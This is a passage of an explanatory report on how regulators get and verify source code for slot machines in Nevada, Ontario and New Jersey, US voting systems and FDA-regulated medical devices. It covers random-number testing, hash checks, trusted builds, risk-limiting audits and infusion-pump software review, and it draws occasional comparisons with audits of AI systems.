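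Small samples also miss small biases. If the seven came up in 4.5 per cent of spins instead of 5, it would appear on average ten fewer times in 2,000 spins, which is well within ordinary variation. Yet with that bias on all three reels, the 500-credit prize would come up 27 per cent less often.

This is why laboratories want so much data. For a game that draws five numbers from 1 to 49, with repeats allowed, GLI says it would need 51 million draws. That makes 255 million numbers, so each of the 49 should appear about 5.2 million times, give or take some 2,300. A number that came up 0.2 per cent too often would appear about 10,400 extra times, which would be hard for a tester to miss. GLI warns manufacturers that it may need hundreds of millions of draws and that collecting them can take months.

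The manufacturer supplies a test program that calls the game's random number generator and writes the results to a file, so nobody has to play the game 51 million times. GLI also asks for the test program's source code to confirm that it produces numbers in the same way as the real game. Evaluators of AI models face a similar problem when a developer gives them a special version or interface for testing, since their results apply to what customers use only if it behaves like what they tested.

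Even an enormous sample can't show that a generator is unpredictable. One that stepped through the 20 reel positions in order would produce perfectly even counts, but a player who knew the order could win at will. Predictable numbers have made frauds possible, including Eddie Tipton's rigging of American lotteries. To guard against this, regulators need to examine how the generator works. For machines approved from January 2027, Nevada will require software generators to be cryptographically secure, meaning that nobody can feasibly work out the next number from the earlier ones. They must also pass a recognised set of randomness tests.

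### From the reviewed code to the running machine

Reviewing the source code is of little use if the casino's machine runs a different program. The first step is to confirm that the finished program was compiled from the reviewed code. In the simplest case, the manufacturer sends GLI both the source code and the finished program. GLI compiles the source code itself and compares the hash of its build with the hash of the manufacturer's. If they match, the reviewed code produced the program. Alternatively, GLI's staff can watch the manufacturer compile the code and take the hashes then.

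Two builds of the same source code may differ, because some compilers write the current date and time into the program. GLI makes the manufacturer responsible for providing a way to account for such differences. Nevada's wording also allows for them, because the laboratory must attest that the source code it reviewed produced "materially identical software" to the product it tested. A hash can't show whether two programs differ in a timestamp or in the prizes they award, so when the hashes don't match, someone has to compare the files and decide which differences matter.

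The laboratory's results also list a SHA-1 hash for each relevant file as it will appear once installed. SHA-1 is an older method than the SHA-256 described earlier, and its hashes are shorter, at 160 bits. The Board's technical standards then require several checks on the machines themselves:

- **At power-up.** The machine hashes its control programs, data and graphics, and compares the results with stored values. It does the same after a game reset or when someone opens the door. If the check fails at power-up, the machine stays unplayable until an attendant intervenes.
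- **On demand.** An inspector in the casino can have the machine compute hashes of its programs, its graphics and data, or both, and compare them with the approved ones.
- **Every day, on servers.** Some games run partly on a central server. The server must check all its control programs at least once every 24 hours, block any that fail, and keep the results for 90 days.

The machine also has to search any rewritable storage for programs that shouldn't be there. Otherwise someone could add an unapproved program without changing any of the approved files.

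These checks all rely on the machine to check its own code, so a rigged program could display the hash that the inspector expects. The standards therefore require that the checking mechanism be protected against alteration, and the reliability of the checks depends on how good that protection is.

In 2017 researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI demonstrated a weakness in SHA-1 by producing two different PDF files with the same hash. In 2020 Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin did this for two files that began with different content of their choice. Both attacks require control over both files, so a thief who wants to replace an approved program still has no practical way to make a substitute with the same hash. A dishonest manufacturer could in principle prepare a fair program and a rigged one with the same hash, submit the first and install the second. But such a pair needs odd-looking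 data, which the manufacturer would have to get past a laboratory that reads and compiles the code.

The on-demand check offers a partial defence because machines must support HMAC SHA-1, which mixes a key into the calculation, as well as plain SHA-1. If the inspector picks a new key each time, two files prepared in advance to share a SHA-1 hash will almost certainly give different results, and the machine can't repeat a stored answer. But to check the result, someone must run the same calculation on the approved file, which the Board no longer receives with a standard submission.

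Moving to a stronger hash would fix this more simply. The regulation already lets the Chair accept another method in the laboratories' results, but the technical standards still require SHA-1 for the on-demand check, even after the Board revised them in February 2026. The rules also allow a server that encrypts its stored hashes to use a key as short as 512 bits. Researchers broke a key of that length for RSA, a widely used encryption method, in 1999.

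### Who checks the laboratories

The manufacturer pays the laboratory, and the two negotiate the price without the state. This gives the laboratory a reason to keep the manufacturer happy. Nevada accepts this conflict of interest and tries to limit it with rules, most of which the Nevada Gaming Commission sets out in the same regulation.

A laboratory needs accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, unless it tests only games without machines. Neither the laboratory nor its staff may have a financial interest in any manufacturer or casino operator, or take part in designing a product. Consulting is allowed if it doesn't include suggestions on how to design or program anything, but this limit is probably hard to apply when a product has just failed a test. For a year after joining from a manufacturer, an employee may not test anything they worked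 on there.

Staff who certify machines, and their managers, must pass background checks. These exclude people with relevant criminal records, links to organised crime or a revoked gambling licence, among others. The checks have limits, though. Ron Harris, who rigged slot machines in the 1990s, worked for the Board.

The laboratory signs a statement, under penalty of perjury, that it followed the Board's requirements and that, to the best of its knowledge, the product complies with Nevada's rules. It must also report any attempt by a manufacturer to influence it improperly. If the Commission finds a laboratory unsuitable, machines it certified can lose their approval if the reasons for that finding also apply to them. This gives manufacturers some reason to avoid a laboratory known to be lenient.

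The Board approves test methods before the laboratories use them, inspects the laboratories periodically, and has "immediate and unfettered access" to their premises at all times. Laboratories must consult the Board before testing any new technology. They must keep their records, even after leaving the business, unless they hand them over to the Board.

A manufacturer in Nevada can choose among the registered laboratories, but the state decides which laboratories may register and how they test. In AI audits, developers mostly decide for themselves who may test their systems and how.

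Nevada's system is much less open to the public, however. Laboratories must keep everything they receive or produce during certification confidential, and protect it with security and access controls, so a player can't read what the reviewer found in a particular machine's code. AI evaluators such as METR and Transluce do publish reports.

### Changes before certification

The same process applies to later versions. To change the control program of its three-reel game, the company needs a new certification from a laboratory and the Chair's approval. In an emergency, the Chair can approve a change that stops cheating or fixes a malfunction before a laboratory has certified it, but the change must not include any other alterations, and the company has to send it to a laboratory within 15 days.

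Software around the machines changes more often, and Nevada has loosened the rules for it. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Approval Categories for Equipment and Systems (ACES) Initiative* (2023) introduced three approval categories for the systems that handle cashless betting, slot accounting, sports betting and similar tasks.

| ACES category | Kind of change | What must happen before release | Laboratory inspection |
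|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No connection with a Nevada rule, such as database tuning | Notice to the Board, with a list of changes and new hashes | Within 180 days |
| 2 | Affects regulated functions, but adds no new features and doesn't affect revenue reports | Approval by the Chair, normally within five business days | Within 180 days |
| 3 | New features, effects on revenue reports, or a material effect on how the system works | Laboratory certification and approval by the Chair | Before release |

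If a category 3 change comes before the 180 days are up, the laboratory must inspect all the earlier changes with it. The Board's 2026 instructions extend the first two categories to interactive gaming systems, which let people gamble through communications technology such as the internet, but slot machines on the casino floor don't qualify.

Under ACES, a casino may run code for half a year before anyone outside the manufacturer has inspected it. The manufacturer also first decides which category a change belongs to, although filing a more serious change under category 1 breaks the regulation. But the manufacturer has to file the hashes before it releases a category 1 change, so a laboratory can later check whether it is inspecting the version that the casinos received. An AI developer that updates its product often could likewise register each version immediately and let auditors examine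 the minor changes later.

### Ontario and New Jersey

*Gaming Device Control Programs*, issued by the Alcohol and Gaming Commission of Ontario, also requires an independent review of the source code of every new control program, and is more specific than Nevada's regulation about what the reviewer must look for. The reviewer follows the code from the random number or the player's input to the result of the game, and confirms that nothing else can change that result. The reviewer also accounts for every other place where the program uses random numbers, checks how the program protects its critical software and data, and looks for hidden code that could enable cheating.

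Ontario is less strict about who can certify the review. The supplier can use an accredited laboratory, or it can authorise a person or group who was not directly involved in developing the machine. On a plain reading, that could be another team in the same company. Such a team costs less, already knows the software and keeps the code inside the company. But it has the same employer as the developers, so its certification is weaker evidence than an outside laboratory's.

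New Jersey instead set up its own laboratory. Under the New Jersey Administrative Code's *Submission requirements*, companies send new or modified gaming products to the Technical Services Bureau of the state's Division of Gaming Enforcement for testing. The division's *Information Required for New Gaming Device Approval* (2005) required all source code, the compiled programs, the chips or other media that stored them, and the compiler or access to it. With these, the state's engineers could read the code and build the program themselves, without relying on a laboratory paid by the manufacturer.

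Engineers from the New Jersey Division of Gaming Enforcement also inspected slot machines in the casinos. The Division's *DGE Slot Machine Inspection Checklist* (2003) had inspectors list every program to be sealed in a machine and its position on the circuit board. A physical seal doesn't depend on the machine's software, so a rigged program can't fake it the way it could fake a hash shown on the screen.

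A state laboratory needs enough engineers to keep up with the industry, and a backlog there can delay every manufacturer at once. New Jersey doesn't treat a product as submitted until the Division has all the documents, hardware and software it needs. Speed was evidently a concern in 2011, when The Press of Atlantic City reported on the Division's laboratory in *Slots get put to the test more quickly now*.

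## How do voting-system certifiers obtain and verify source code?

The Help America Vote Act of 2002 created the Election Assistance Commission, a small federal agency that accredits test laboratories and certifies voting systems against its Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG). Participation is voluntary for both manufacturers and states. No federal law stops a county from buying an uncertified voting machine, whereas Nevada can keep uncertified slot machines out of its casinos.

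Some state laws make all or part of the voluntary federal certification programme mandatory, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Order 14248* (2025). States also run their own tests, and state or local officials decide what to buy. A manufacturer that wants to sell across the country therefore needs the federal certificate, and must hand over its source code to get it. A voluntary standard for AI audits could become binding in the same way if enough states or large buyers required it.

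### Application and laboratory

The Election Assistance Commission's *Voting System Testing and Certification Program Manual Version 3.1* (2022) sets out the certification procedure. The manufacturer registers with the Commission, then submits an application that lists every device in the system, includes diagrams of how the parts interact, and names a coding convention (style rules for programmers) for each programming language. The Commission accepts or rejects the application within five business days.

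The manufacturer also chooses and pays the laboratory. The Election Assistance Commission's *Hart Verity Vanguard 1.1 Application Approval Letter* (2025) records that Hart InterCivic picked SLI Compliance for its Verity Vanguard 1.1 system. A manufacturer can't change laboratories later without a good reason and the Commission's written consent, which makes it harder to drop a strict laboratory for a lenient one. The Commission also has to approve the laboratory's test plan and final report. SLI's report on Vanguard 1.1 had reached revision 6.0 by the time of the Commission's *Hart Verity Vanguard 1.1 Test Report Approval Letter* (2026).

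The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) assesses the laboratories' competence, and the Election Assistance Commission accredits them. Neither a laboratory nor its employees may have a financial interest in a system they test. The Commission could waive its conflict-of-interest rules until it abolished these waivers in March 2026, according to its *Tally Vote Package Approving VSTL Program Manual Version 3.1* (2026).

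### The 1 per cent rule

Before full testing begins, the laboratory checks whether the system is ready for it. It reviews the documents, runs a mock election with five to ten ballots, and reads at least 1 per cent of the lines of code in every software package. For a modified system, it reads at least 1 per cent of the changed code. It does this to find out whether the code is mature and free of systematic faults before spending months on it.

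When the Commission first proposed this rule, Hall (2011) criticised it in *Public Comment on the Voting System Testing & Certification Program Manual*, written for ACCURATE, an academic research centre on voting technology. The draft gave no guidance on how to choose the lines, so a laboratory might take them all from one unusually good or bad part of the program. It also counted blank lines and comments as code, so a laboratory could in theory meet the requirement by reading only comments. ACCURATE proposed that the laboratory pick whole functions (self-contained pieces of a program) at random until they added up to 1 per cent.

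Choosing the sample at random would make it much more informative about common faults. If 5 per cent of a program's functions had the same fault, 100 functions picked at random would include at least one faulty function 99.4 per cent of the time. But if a programmer had hidden a single malicious function among 10,000, the same sample would miss it 99 per cent of the time, so finding no malicious code in the sample wouldn't show that the program had none.

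Version 3.1 of the manual includes the 1 per cent rule but still doesn't specify how the laboratory should choose the lines. It isn't clear which version is in force, because in autumn 2026 the Election Assistance Commission's *Certified Voting Systems* page still linked to Version 3.0. The rule evidently applies under both, since it isn't on the Commission's published list of changes between them.

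### The full review

After reviewing the initial 1 per cent sample, the laboratory must complete its review of the manufacturer's source code before it compiles the final program.

The test laboratory reviews the code for compliance with the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG). The current version, VVSG 2.0, requires among other things that programmers follow a recognised coding convention, check inputs, and guard against numbers that grow too large for the space reserved for them. A 16-bit vote counter, for example, can't go above 65,535, and without a safeguard the next vote returns it to zero. A test election with a few thousand ballots would never trigger this fault, but a reviewer can spot it in one line of code.

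A program can meet all these rules and still be easy to attack, so the Commission has added penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into the system. The laboratory first writes an analysis of likely threats, which the Commission must approve. Its testers then attack the machines with seals and security settings in place, as in a real election. The manufacturer must attest that it has addressed every critical vulnerability they find.

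| Software | What the laboratory reads | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| All packages, at the readiness stage | At least 1% of the lines in each | Whether the code is mature enough to test |
| The manufacturer's own code, new system | The code delivered for certification | Compliance with the guidelines |
| The manufacturer's own code, modified system | Changed files, and sometimes others if it can't confirm that they are unchanged | Compliance of the changes |
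| Off-the-shelf products | Nothing; it compares hashes | Whether the copy is unmodified |

### Operating systems and other bought-in software

Voting machines and the computers that manage them also run software that the manufacturer bought or downloaded, such as an operating system or an antivirus program. The manufacturer usually can't provide the source code for a product like Windows, and that code is many times longer than the voting program's.

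The laboratory therefore gets these products from trusted outside sources and checks their hashes, as the Election Assistance Commission's *What is a trusted build and why is it used?* explains. This stops a manufacturer from supplying a doctored copy of Windows, but it doesn't show whether genuine Windows has a flaw an attacker could use. ACCURATE supported the practice in 2011 and suggested a clearer sentence on recording where each product came from. The manual now contains that sentence almost word for word.

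The Election Assistance Commission relies on a separate federal programme to review the security of encryption. The software or hardware that encrypts vote data must pass that review first, and in June 2026 the Commission issued guidance on how this requirement applies under VVSG 2.0.

### A trusted build in Huntsville

In Nevada, a laboratory may watch the manufacturer compile the program. In the Commission's programme the laboratory compiles it and the manufacturer may watch. The trusted build has three main steps:

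1. The laboratory completely erases a computer, sets up the operating system and compilers it needs, and copies and hashes the result.
2. It confirms from the hashes that the source code is the code it reviewed, compiles it, and hashes the finished programs and the installation media.
3. It installs the programs on the voting machines under test and records a hash of every file on each device.

Because of the third step, the laboratory tests the same program that it compiled from the reviewed code.

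In July 2025, for example, staff of the laboratory Pro V&V in Huntsville, Alabama, built the software for Smartmatic's VSR1 voting system while a Smartmatic employee watched (Pro V&V, 2025). For the voting devices, they used two Dell laptops running the Ubuntu operating system. One prepared a "trusted cache", apparently the ready-made components that the programs need, and the other combined it with the source code.

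The build used two encrypted archives, one containing the source code and the other the cache. The record lists their SHA-256 hashes, which begin 3568f5d9 and 8ee17578 respectively. The build produced thirteen files, including installers for a ballot-marking device and two kinds of scanner, and tools for extracting hashes from each. The staff then copied the laptops' entire disks and hashed the copies. If anyone later disputes the build, an investigator can repeat it from those copies.

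In the record for Smartmatic's election-management software, which Pro V&V built the week before, one SHA-256 hash begins with the letter v, although these hashes use only digits and the letters a to f. The other 64 characters have the right form, so somebody probably typed an extra letter. The mistake does no harm here, but a program that compared the files with this list would report a mismatch. Version 3.1 of the manual requires laboratories to provide their lists of approved hashes in a format that software can read.

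A member of the public can use the record to check whether a copy of a finished file matches the one that Pro V&V built. But the hashes don't show what is in the source code, or whether Pro V&V really compiled the file from it, so the public has to trust the laboratory and the Commission on both.

### The deposit and the checks in county offices

Before certification, the laboratory must send the Commission's repository the source code, the compiled programs, the build scripts and instructions, the technical documents, hashes, and the storage media or virtual machine used for the build. Officials from the manufacturer and the laboratory sign a letter, under penalty of law, confirming the build and the delivery.

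Nevada's Board stopped routinely collecting source code in 2026, but the Commission still keeps everything it would need to rebuild a certified voting system. Counties often use these systems for more than a decade, and the manufacturer might close or lose its files in that time. The drawback of keeping all this is that one agency has to protect the code of every manufacturer in the programme.

Local officials can check their machines without the source code. The manufacturer must give them a tool that hashes the installed files and compares the results with the approved list. The manual requires the tool to work without using software installed on the voting system. Typically, an official starts the machine from a separate drive, so the installed program isn't running and can't report a false hash. This check is stronger than the slot machine's, which runs on the machine it is checking.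 The laboratory tests the tool during certification.

Some devices cannot start from a separate drive, so the manufacturer must supply another procedure for them. Hart's workstations have a manual procedure that uses PowerShell, a command tool built into Windows, according to the Election Assistance Commission's *HRT 01720 Approval Letter* (2025). If officials run the command in the workstation's own copy of Windows, the check is only as reliable as that copy. Even a good tool helps only if staff use it and control who can reach the machines. That control failed in Mesa County, Colorado, and Coffee County, Georgia, where outsiders copied the voting software.

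The Commission must approve any change to a certified system. If the change is minor, meaning that it doesn't alter the counting logic and takes less than about 100 hours to review, the manufacturer only has to submit the laboratory's endorsement with it. Just before an election, a state's chief election official and the manufacturer can jointly request a waiver for an urgent change. The waiver expires 60 days after the election, and the manufacturer must still submit the change for testing.

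### State escrow laws and the Diebold dispute

Some states, including Colorado and California, also require manufacturers to deposit their source code in escrow with the state or an independent agent, which releases it only under set conditions. Escrow guarantees that a copy of the code will exist if there is a dispute, but somebody still has to read it and confirm that it matches the program in the machines.

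North Carolina's 2005 law went further. The state legislature passed it in response to the November 2004 election, when electronic machines in Carteret County lost more than 4,400 votes. The law required manufacturers to deposit all software relevant to a voting system, including its source code, and to name the programmers who wrote it. It also required the state to have the code reviewed before certifying a system.

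Diebold Election Systems, then one of the largest manufacturers, asked a court to protect it from the law's penalties. Its machines ran Microsoft's Windows, and it argued that it had no right to hand over Microsoft's source code and couldn't name Microsoft's programmers. The judge dismissed the case in November 2005. State officials then certified Diebold's system anyway, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued to overturn the certification. Diebold withdrew from the state in December.

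Diebold's objection about Windows was reasonable, because no voting-machine company could have delivered its source code. The Commission requires the manufacturer's own code and only a hash check for the rest, which is less thorough but feasible. The same problem will arise in writing rules for AI auditors, since many companies build their products on someone else's model and can't give an auditor its weights.

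Wisconsin instead gives access to code when a candidate obtains a recount. Each party to the recount may appoint people to examine the escrowed software, provided that they sign a confidentiality agreement. After the 2016 presidential election, the Green Party's candidate, Jill Stein, used this right, and two manufacturers went to court to stop her reviewers from publicly stating their conclusions. The courts sided with Stein. As with the AI evaluators' contracts, the right to see the code would have been of limited use without a right to publish findings.

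### Checking the result without trusting the code

Reviewers can still miss a fault after all these steps. ACCURATE's researchers helped review voting systems in California and Ohio in 2007. In California, they had all the materials that a laboratory would have, but they struggled to work out exactly how the laboratories had run their tests. To guard against missed faults, VVSG 2.0, which the Commission adopted in 2021, requires software independence, which means that an undetected software error must not be able to cause an undetectable change in the result. Ronald Rivest and John Wack proposed this rule in 2006.

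The guidelines allow two kinds of voting system. One keeps a paper record that each voter can check before casting a ballot. The other uses cryptography to let people verify that the system recorded and counted their votes correctly. According to the Congressional Research Service, nobody sells the second kind, so in practice the guidelines require paper.

Paper ballots are useful only if someone checks them. In a risk-limiting audit, officials draw paper ballots at random and read them by hand until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count all the ballots by hand. The risk limit is the greatest chance that the audit will let a wrong winner stand.

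Suppose the machines report that Adams beat Brown by 55 per cent to 45, and officials set the risk limit at 5 per cent. A method called BRAVO, which Mark Lindeman, Philip Stark and Vincent Yates published in 2012, works as follows:

- The officials start with a score of 1.
- For every ballot for Adams, they multiply the score by 1.10, which is the reported share of 55 per cent divided by 50.
- For every ballot for Brown, they multiply it by 0.90, which is 45 divided by 50.
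- They stop when the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit.

If the first 600 ballots include 330 for Adams and 270 for Brown, the score is 1.10³³⁰ × 0.90²⁷⁰, or about 20.2, and the officials can confirm that Adams won. If they find 300 for each, the score is only about 0.05, and they have to keep drawing ballots.

The threshold is 20 because, if the election were tied, the probability that the score would ever reach 20 is at most 1 in 20. In a tie, half of the ballots would multiply the score by 1.10 and half by 0.90. These average to 1, so the score would not tend to grow. If Adams had lost, the probability of reaching 20 would be even lower.

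The number of ballots officials need to check depends mainly on the margin and hardly at all on the size of the electorate. For a 55 to 45 result, they need to check about 600 on average, whether 200,000 or 20 million people voted. For 51 to 49, they need about 15,000. Officials need far fewer if they can match each paper ballot with the machine's record of it.

None of this requires access to the code, but it does require an accurate paper record of what voters wanted. If officials lose ballots or someone adds false ones, the audit may confirm the wrong winner. Ballot-marking devices, on which people vote on a screen and then print their ballot, can also print the wrong vote. In a study published in 2020, researchers at the University of Michigan ran a mock election in which such devices changed one vote on every printed ballot. Without a reminder to check the printout, only about 7 per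 cent of the participants reported the error to a poll worker. An audit of those ballots would have treated the changed votes as correct.

A paper audit also doesn't reveal whether a machine records how individuals voted or whether it will break down on election day, so officials still need code review and testing. The guidelines require only that a system can be audited, and each state decides by law whether to audit it. Colorado held the first statewide risk-limiting audits in 2017.

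Some AI outputs allow a similar check. If a separate program can verify a mathematical proof, nobody needs to trust the model that wrote it. But a claim that a model will refuse to help with a biological weapon covers every prompt that someone might send it, and an auditor can't sample future prompts the way an election auditor samples paper ballots.

### The first VVSG 2.0 systems and an empty Commission

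Hart InterCivic's Verity Vanguard 1.0 became the first system certified to VVSG 2.0 on 7 July 2025, more than four years after the Commission adopted the guidelines. Texas later became the sixth state to approve Vanguard, according to the company. By October 2026 the Commission listed four systems certified to VVSG 2.0.

In September 2026, VotingWorks (2026), a non-profit manufacturer, announced the first federal certification of an open-source voting system. Anyone can read the system's code, so reviewers need no special permission. A county still needs the trusted build and the hashes to check its own machines.

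President Donald Trump tried to change the guidelines in March 2025 with Executive Order 14248, which told the Commission to require paper records that voters can verify and to bar ballots that store votes in a barcode or QR code, except where voters with disabilities need them. Many ballot-marking devices print such a code next to the readable text. If a scanner counts the code, voters can't check what it is counting. An audit that reads the text by hand can catch a mismatch between the two, but the order would have prevented the problem by barring the codes.

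The order also directed the Commission to rescind all certifications based on earlier standards. The Brennan Center's *Amicus brief in State of Washington v. Trump* argued that this would leave many states without legally compliant voting systems. The Commission drafted version 2.1 of the guidelines in response, but its technical advisory committee postponed a vote on the draft in July 2025. In January 2026, federal judge John Chun barred the Commission from changing the guidelines to exclude machines that count votes from barcodes or QR codes, according to Votebeat's *New federal ruling is latest defeat to Trump administration’s election agenda* (2026).

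In July 2026 Trump fired two of the three remaining commissioners and the third resigned, according to Roll Call's *After Thursday night firings, election commission has no members* (2026). Certification evidently continued, since VotingWorks announced its certificate more than two months later. But only the commissioners can adopt new guidelines, and the law requires their vote to revoke a laboratory's accreditation. With none in office, nobody could remove a laboratory that did its work badly.

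## Why do medical-device regulators usually work without the source code?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a pacemaker or an infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's body at a set rate. A fault in either device can kill, but the FDA normally sees less of the software than a Nevada test laboratory sees of a slot machine's. It reads the manufacturer's documents about what the software must do, what could go wrong and how the company tested it. It also inspects factories, collects accident reports and can act against devices already on sale.

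### What the manufacturer submits

The FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) lists the documents manufacturers are currently expected to submit. This is guidance, so a manufacturer may submit something else that satisfies the law. A device needs "enhanced" documentation if a software failure could, without any safeguards, create a probable risk of death or serious injury. Other devices need only "basic" documentation. In the FDA's examples, a forehead thermometer is basic, while a hospital infusion pump and an AI program that screens retinal images are enhanced.

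| Item | Basic | Enhanced |
|---|---|---|
| Software description, requirements and architecture diagrams | Submit | Submit |
| Risk file: plan, assessment and report | Submit | Submit |
| Design specification (how the software meets each requirement) | Keep in the company's files | Submit |
| Development and maintenance practices | Summary | Summary and full maintenance and version-control plans |
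| Tests | Summary of all tests, full records for the whole system | Full records for each part and for parts working together as well |
| Version history and known defects | Submit | Submit |
| Source code | Not listed | Not listed |

For development practices, a manufacturer can instead declare that it follows the relevant parts of IEC 62304, an international standard for medical software.

The guidance mentions source code only as something for the manufacturer to check, for instance by having engineers inspect it and trace it to the design. But the FDA reserves the right to request any additional information it needs to evaluate a submission. That wording doesn't exclude code, so a reviewer can ask for it when the documents leave a question open. In the webinar on the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2023), an official said the agency had tried to identify the minimum it generally needs, and expected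 developers to have these documents already.

That minimum has shrunk for some devices. The FDA's *Guidance for the Content of Premarket Submissions for Software* (2005) requested the design specification even for devices that could cause only minor injury. Manufacturers of such devices can now usually keep it in their own files instead of submitting it.

### One fault in an infusion pump

Most infusion pumps reach the American market through a procedure called 510(k). The manufacturer shows that its pump is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and the FDA assesses the differences, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

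The FDA's *White Paper* (2010) describes a real fault called "key bounce", in which a pump sometimes registered one press of the zero key as two. If a nurse entered 10 millilitres an hour, the pump could be set to 100, which could be fatal with a strong painkiller.

A manufacturer has to list such a hazard in the risk file and link it to the safeguard and the tests. The FDA calls this traceability. The entries might look like this:

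| Document | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment, HAZ-014 | One key press registers twice, so the pump runs at ten times the intended rate |
| Requirement, SRS-102 | The pump must ignore a second signal from the same key within 50 milliseconds |
| Design, SDS-087 | Each key press starts a timer, and the keypad program discards further signals from that key until the timer ends |
| Test of one part, UT-231 | Send the keypad program two signals 20 milliseconds apart; it must register one digit |
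| Test of connected parts, INT-064 | Repeat with the dose screen attached; the screen must show one digit |
| Test of the whole pump, SYS-019 | Press zero 10,000 times; the pump must register 10,000 zeros |

Because software failures are hard to predict, the FDA advises manufacturers to assume a failure probability of 1 when they have no realistic estimate, so they can't dismiss a hazard by calling the fault rare. The FDA also ranks the remedies: design changes first, then protective measures such as alarms, then warnings in the manual.

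A reviewer can follow this chain without seeing any code, and can ask for a better test. If none of the 10,000 presses registers twice, the manufacturer can be 95 per cent confident only that the fault occurs less than about once in 3,300 presses. A busy hospital would reach 3,300 presses quickly. An engineer with the source code could check in a few minutes whether the timer works as described, although the keypad would still need testing.

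The larger weakness is that the chain starts with hazards somebody thought of. Suppose the program reserves space for a 20-character drug name and a nurse selects one with 25 characters. In what programmers call a buffer overflow, the last five could overwrite neighbouring memory, which might hold the infusion rate. If nobody listed this as a hazard and the testers used only short names, every test in the file would pass.

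The manufacturer must also list the known defects it has decided not to fix, with their effect on safety and its reasons for leaving them. Its version history ends with the version to be sold and notes any differences from the tested one. The FDA relies on the company's word for this, because the guidance doesn't ask for a hash that a hospital could compare with the program in its pump.

### Factory inspections and the 2026 quality rule

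Federal rules require manufacturers to develop devices under a documented quality system, with planned reviews, tests and control over changes, and inspectors check whether they do. Under section 704 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, FDA staff may enter a device factory at reasonable times and read and copy the records that the Act requires the company to keep. For some devices whose sale or use the FDA restricts, they can examine almost everything in the factory that bears on compliance, except such things as financial and pricing data. The section doesn't mention source code, so an inspector who wanted it would have to argue that it was among the records covered.

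A revised FDA quality rule took effect on 2 February 2026. It adopts ISO 13485, the international standard for device manufacturers' quality systems, which the FDA considers substantially similar to the old rule. The new rule also lets inspectors routinely read a company's internal audits, audits of suppliers and management reviews, which the old rule exempted so that staff would write them candidly. Inspectors can now learn which weaknesses the company had already found, but its staff may put less in writing. AI auditors who ask for internal test reports face the same trade-off.

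After many accidents with infusion pumps, the FDA inspected all 20 manufacturers registered with it in November 2011. According to its *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*, the agency keeps those with serious findings under surveillance until they correct the problems, and inspects the others every two years. It reports that the results have improved. It can also inspect a factory before clearing a new pump.

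An inspector can confirm that engineers reviewed the code and recorded the result, but not that the review was done well. The FDA concedes that assessing the development process gives "only indirect insight into the 'goodness' of the resulting software".

### Accident reports, recalls and lawsuits

Once a device is on sale, the manufacturer must tell the FDA when it learns that the device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, normally within 30 days. It must also report malfunctions that would be likely to contribute to one if they happened again. Companies carry out most recalls voluntarily, but the FDA can order one.

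The system depends on companies reporting promptly and on the FDA acting on what it receives. *Killed by Code* (Sandler, Ohrstrom and colleagues, 2010) describes a case in which both failed. In 2002 Guidant noticed that one model of its implantable defibrillators could short-circuit. It corrected the manufacturing but kept selling the earlier units without telling doctors or patients. In 2004 it reported two such failures to the FDA, which did not make them public. In 2005 Joshua Oukrop, aged 21, died when his defibrillator failed to deliver a shock.

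Injured patients can sue, which gives manufacturers another reason to be careful, and a court may order a company to show its code to the patient's experts. But in 2008 the Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that patients generally can't bring state-law claims over the safety of a device that has passed premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review. Manufacturers of 510(k) devices, such as the typical infusion pump, mostly don't have this protection, because in 1996 the Court allowed suits over a device cleared that way. Liability is therefore weakest for the riskiest devices, including implanted defibrillators.

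### When the FDA analysed code

From 2005 to 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps, including more than 500 deaths (FDAnews, *FDA Targets Infusion Pumps in First Classwide Action*, 2010). Manufacturers recalled pumps 87 times, and for 14 of those recalls the FDA saw a reasonable probability of death or serious harm. User errors caused some accidents, but the FDA concluded that many problems came from poor design and engineering, and that dealing with them case by case had not worked.

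In April 2010 it wrote to the manufacturers and offered to analyse their source code before they applied for clearance. Its engineers would use static analysis, in which a program searches the code for likely errors without running it. This program traces the paths the software could take, including ones no tester has tried, so it could flag the overflow in the drug name even if nobody had listed that hazard. It also works much faster than a person. At 150 lines an hour, a typical pace for careful review, one engineer would need about four months to read the 100,000 lines a modern pump may contain.

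The offer was voluntary. The FDA lists it among the initiative's accomplishments but does not say how many companies accepted it or what defects, if any, its engineers found in their pumps.

After a serious failure, a medical device's manufacturer must find the cause and report it to the FDA, as BioSpace's *Using Static Analysis To Evaluate Software In Medical Devices* explains. FDA researchers tried static analysis as a way to examine such devices themselves. Mobility Engineering's *Static Analysis* reports that in one case study they spent 210 hours with a tool called CodeSonar and found more than 100 defects underlying critical functions. The device was evidently already on sale, so its manufacturer should have tested it thoroughly. Some of the defects may have been harmless in practice, and one device is weak evidence about others.

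In 2014 the FDA recommended that pump manufacturers submit a safety assurance case, a structured argument that links each hazard to the safeguards and the evidence that they work (Federal Register, 2014). It did not go on to require code from every manufacturer. An earlier pilot with 30 submissions had led to more clearances and fewer withdrawn applications, with no significant change in the FDA's review time, although manufacturers took longer to answer its questions. The applications went more smoothly, but these results don't show that the pumps became safer.

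### Should manufacturers publish the code?

*Killed by Code* came out three months after the FDA's offer. Its publisher, the Software Freedom Law Center, provides legal services to free and open-source software developers, so it had an interest in the subject. Sandler and colleagues welcomed the offer but objected that it was voluntary. They wanted the FDA to make manufacturers of life-critical implants publish their source code, or at least to keep a copy itself in case a manufacturer went bankrupt. In the Center's press release, Sandler also called for the FDA to review the code it received (both documents are in Software Freedom Law Center, 2010).

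Advocates of disclosing the code mainly argue that secrecy keeps patients, doctors and independent engineers from finding faults without stopping attackers. In 2008, a team that included the security researcher Kevin Fu partly worked out a defibrillator's radio protocol without the manufacturer's help. Using cheap equipment, the researchers could read private data, turn off the treatment and make the device deliver a shock that could disrupt a normal heartbeat. The experiment supports the argument about secrecy, but it also shows that outsiders can find a dangerous flaw without the source code.

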